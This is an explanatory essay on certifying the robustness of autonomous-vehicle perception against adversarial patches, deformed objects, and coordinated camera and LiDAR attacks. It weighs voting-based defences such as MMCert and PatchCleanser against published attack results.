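### Why a patch is easier to certify than scattered pixels

A certificate for 2,000 arbitrary pixels has to cover every set of 2,000 pixels, and a KITTI image has about 10^5,599 such sets. A square patch of about the same area, 45 by 45 pixels, has fewer than 400,000 possible positions in the image.

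MMCert cannot benefit from this difference because it samples pixels regardless of position, so a patch is as likely to appear in a random sample as the same number of scattered pixels. The defender has to hide or keep whole regions to benefit.

For example, if each copy of a KITTI image shows only a vertical strip 20 pixels wide, and strips may wrap around the edge, there are 1,242 possible strips, one starting at each column. A patch 45 pixels wide touches at most 64 strips, or 5%, so a lead of just over 10% of the votes is enough to certify the leading answer. But an attacker who can choose pixels freely can touch more than half of the strips with only 32 pixels, spaced 20 columns apart, which rules out any certificate. Strips would suit a question about the whole scene, such as whether the road ahead is blocked, better than labelling every pixel, because each copy shows little of the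 road.

PatchCleanser's masks use the same advantage. Its certificates cover patches of up to 2% of an ImageNet photograph. At KITTI resolution, 2% is about 9,300 pixels, enough for most of the patches in the table. But those results are for classifying photographs, and they do not show that a road detector would be equally accurate with parts of the scene hidden.

### One object that misleads two sensors

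A guarantee against one corrupted stream is useful only if an attacker has difficulty corrupting two. Corrupting two seems difficult if each sensor needs its own attack. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so it hardly affects LiDAR. False laser signals aimed at the LiDAR may leave the camera image unchanged. Combining the two attacks would cost more and require precise timing.

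*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang et al., 2021) avoided this difficulty by changing an object's shape, which affects both sensors at once. The researchers designed slightly deformed traffic cones, benches and toy cars and inserted them digitally into 100 KITTI scenes per object type. An attack counted as successful only if the camera detector and the LiDAR detector both missed the object, so no rule for merging their final detections could recover it. The success rate was 100% for cones and benches, and between 91% and 97% for toy cars, depending on the combination of detectors. All the detectors found the undistorted objects in the same scenes.

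The physical evidence is more limited. Cao and colleagues 3D-printed an altered 75-centimetre cube and recorded it with a LiDAR unit on a real vehicle. The detector found an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames but the altered one in one of 108. To test both sensors together, they printed an altered cone at less than a sixth of its full size and placed it on a miniature road. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions but found an ordinary cone at 19. In a simulator, a car running the Apollo driving software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs but stopped for an ordinary cone every time.

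In a car with a camera, LiDAR and radar, this attack corrupts two of the three streams, which is more than any method can correct in general. Certified detection remains possible only if the radar can recognise the obstacle by itself. Cao and colleagues suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDAR units at different positions, but note that an object's shape may affect radar readings too. A second camera adds little to the guarantee if the same object corrupts the input to both.

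MMCert's joint budget already allows for coordinated attacks on both streams, so the problem here is again the size of the attack. A full-sized cone 7 metres away covers between about 2,600 pixels of a KITTI image (if its outline is a triangle) and 5,300 (if it is a rectangle).

The two scenes that a certificate compares must also have the same correct answer. If the attacker replaces an ordinary cone with an altered one, the correct answer stays the same, and a certificate could in principle guarantee it. But if the attacker places a cone on an empty road, the correct answer changes. A proof that the model would still report an empty road would then guarantee that it misses the cone, which could cause an accident.

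### Newer attacks on several sensors

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) extends the threat to objects that do not exist. It simulated false camera and LiDAR data that placed the same imaginary object at the same position for both sensors, across 400 KITTI scenes. The attack deceived the fusion model in 85.5% of cases. Khan inserted the data directly and did not build equipment to produce the signals, so this rate does not measure how often a roadside attack would succeed. Checking whether the sensors agree cannot expose the attack, because the false camera and LiDAR data match.

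*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only a few targeted sensor fusion, and the review identifies limited real-world testing as a gap. It cites an attack by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time and got past redundancy checks. If the car has only those three sensor streams, no voting scheme can give a guarantee against such an attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists fragile multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

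### Shared timing, calibration and training data

Streams can fail together even if nobody attacks the sensors, because the car needs calibration data on the sensors' relative positions to combine a LiDAR point with a camera pixel. Khan, Islam and Hasan explain that early fusion, which merges the data before detection, depends on precise calibration. Late fusion, which merges finished detections, also uses calibration to decide whether a camera box and a LiDAR box belong to the same object. False calibration data can therefore corrupt the combined result while both sensors work correctly.

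A shared clock creates a similar dependence. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If one sensor's time stamps are wrong by a tenth of a second, the car may place the same obstacle at two distances. If all the sensors take their time from one faulty clock, the fault affects all the streams.

Tampering with shared training labels can also affect several detectors at once, as in feature partition aggregation, and models can share weaknesses even without tampering. In Cao and colleagues' tests, toy cars designed to fool one combination of detectors also fooled the others about 75% of the time.

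The defender can therefore list all the streams each possible attack reaches, instead of counting sensors. Correction is possible only if, for any two attacks on the list, the streams that neither attack reaches determine the answer. This is the earlier 2s condition with actual groups of streams in place of a fixed number. If the list contains a printed object that fools both camera and LiDAR, and a separate attack on the radar, correction is impossible for a car with only these three sensors because the two attacks together reach every stream.

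### Attacks through the camera alone

Whole-stream voting is better suited to the attacks by Cheng and colleagues, which change only the camera image. They tested six fusion models that normally get most of their accuracy from LiDAR. A patch on a vehicle lowered that vehicle's average detection score from 0.73 to 0.16 and hardly affected the detection of other objects.

The patch on the road affected only two of the six models, but it made them miss many nearby objects. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure here, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. In the scene with the patch, it dropped from 0.82 to 0.35 for one version of BEVFusion and from 0.89 to 0.55 for another. Both versions process images with a transformer, which combines information from distant parts of the picture. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one of them with a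 convolutional network, which works more locally, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects.

In a physical test, they photographed three people near the printed road patch and replaced the camera images in existing recordings with these photographs. The average detection score for the people was 0.67 without the patch and 0.22 with it. The LiDAR data came from the original recordings, so this was not a test of a complete car. The attacker also knew the model's parameters.

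LiDAR-only models are immune to all these patches. On the nuScenes driving benchmark, they are not much less accurate than the fusion models that the patches fooled.

| Model | LiDAR only, mAP | Camera and LiDAR, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.692 | 0.699 |
| BEVFusion (first version) | 0.649 | 0.679 |
| TransFusion | 0.655 | 0.689 |
| UVTR | 0.609 | 0.654 |
| BEVFusion (second version) | 0.576 | 0.664 |

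Leaving out the camera lowers the first version of BEVFusion's benchmark score by three percentage points, while the road patch lowered the score by 47 points in its test scene. When fusion is trained only for clean accuracy, adding the camera therefore brings little benefit and a large risk. But a LiDAR-only car is exposed to attacks on its LiDAR and cannot tell what color a traffic light is.

A majority vote among separate camera, LiDAR and radar models would withstand such a patch if all three agreed without it, while a vote between camera and LiDAR models alone would be tied. Cheng and colleagues likewise note that a disagreement between two sensors can trigger an alarm but doesn't show which sensor to trust.

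Voting on detections is also more complicated than voting on a label, because the system has to match boxes that describe the same object across models, or have each model predict a label from a fixed set for each area of the road. The whole-stream calculations assume the second approach, and nobody appears to have measured certified accuracy for a complete driving detector of this kind.

### Is a small certificate worth having?

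One argument for small certificates is that they still guarantee a minimum level of robustness, regardless of which attacks are known.

In Cao and colleagues' tests, the best filter for the sensor data reduced their attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without making ordinary cones harder to detect. In a separate test with benches, retraining a camera detector on altered objects reduced the success rate to 69%. Neither defence is close to adequate, and attackers who know about such filters have often found ways around them. Cao and colleagues did not test certified defences, because those available covered only small digital changes.

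A defence may withstand attacks well beyond its certified budget. On handwritten digits, the attack Levine and Feizi tried had to change far more pixels than their proof covered. MMCert might also withstand patches much larger than 35 pixels, but Wang and colleagues report only certified results and no attack tests.

How useful the floor is depends on the threat. A budget of 35 pixels is relevant to faulty pixels and to digital attacks that change a few points. But it rules out none of the patches that succeeded in Cheng and colleagues' tests, so a manufacturer would still need attack tests to argue that a car is safe from printed patches. A certificate against one corrupted stream would cover camera-only patches of any size, so it would offer much more protection on the road if the remaining sensors are good enough.

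### From one frame to a decision

A car usually combines detections from several frames before it brakes, which can make the decision easier to certify. Suppose the car brakes if it detects an obstacle in at least three of the last ten frames. If three of those frames have certificates for "obstacle", no attack within the budget can prevent braking, even if it succeeds in the other seven. Proving that an attacker cannot make the car brake on a clear road takes more certificates, because eight of the ten frames must be certified as "clear".

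Waiting for more frames helps little if the attack stays in view. In Cao and colleagues' simulation, both detectors missed the cone in every frame of every run. The number of altered pixels also grows as the car approaches. A patch half a metre square covers about 600 pixels of a KITTI image at 15 metres and 5,200 at 5 metres, so a certificate that holds at a distance can no longer apply by the time the car has to act.

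Some attacks work only at close range. A larger road patch, 3 by 5 metres, lowered mAP by 59% to 71% at 7 to 9 metres, but by less than 1% at 10 metres. A car that stored its earlier detections of people might resist this attack, though not if someone stepped into the road later. Stored detections would not help against Cao and colleagues' cone, which went undetected in over 95% of tests at 5 to 35 metres.

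Feeding several frames into MMCert at once does not solve the problem either. If the defender spreads the 9,000 visible colour pixels over ten frames, each copy contains 900 pixels per frame. The certificate would then tolerate about ten times as many altered pixels in an attack on a single frame. But a patch that appears in all ten frames also corrupts ten times as many pixels, so the certificate still tolerates only about 35 per frame.

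The statistical risk also accumulates. An hour of driving at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames, so the defender can keep the chance of any false certificate in that hour below 0.1% by dividing the permitted error by 36,000. A hundred unanimous votes on one question then prove only that the vote share is at least 84%, instead of 93%. COMMIT's certificates for a turning or approaching car do not solve this problem, because they cover a range of positions in a simulated scene rather than a sequence of decisions on the road.

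### A hundred runs in a tenth of a second

KITTI's sensors recorded ten frames per second, so a model that keeps pace has 100 milliseconds for each frame. Wang and colleagues run the base model 100 times per input, which leaves one millisecond per run if the runs happen one after another. They give no run times, but Cohen and colleagues needed 150 milliseconds for 100 runs on an ImageNet photograph, and a KITTI image has about nine times as many pixels.

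The delay matters more than the electricity bill. If each run took 20 milliseconds, 100 successive runs would take two seconds. At 25 miles per hour, the car would travel 22 metres in that time, about three times the 7-metre braking distance that Cao and colleagues assume for this speed. The copies do not depend on one another, so a car could run them in parallel, but it would then need up to a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary system.

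A manufacturer could instead calculate certificates in advance on recorded scenes to estimate how often the voted model is provably robust in similar traffic, but this would not certify the scene in front of the car. The car would still have to run the voted model, because the proof does not apply to a single run of the base model. Using fewer votes on the road would save time but lead to more abstentions.

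Whole-stream schemes need far fewer runs, so they fit much more easily into 100 milliseconds. With three sensors and one model for each, the car runs three models per frame. The stricter rule adapted from PatchCleanser, which hides one or two of five streams, takes at most 15 runs.
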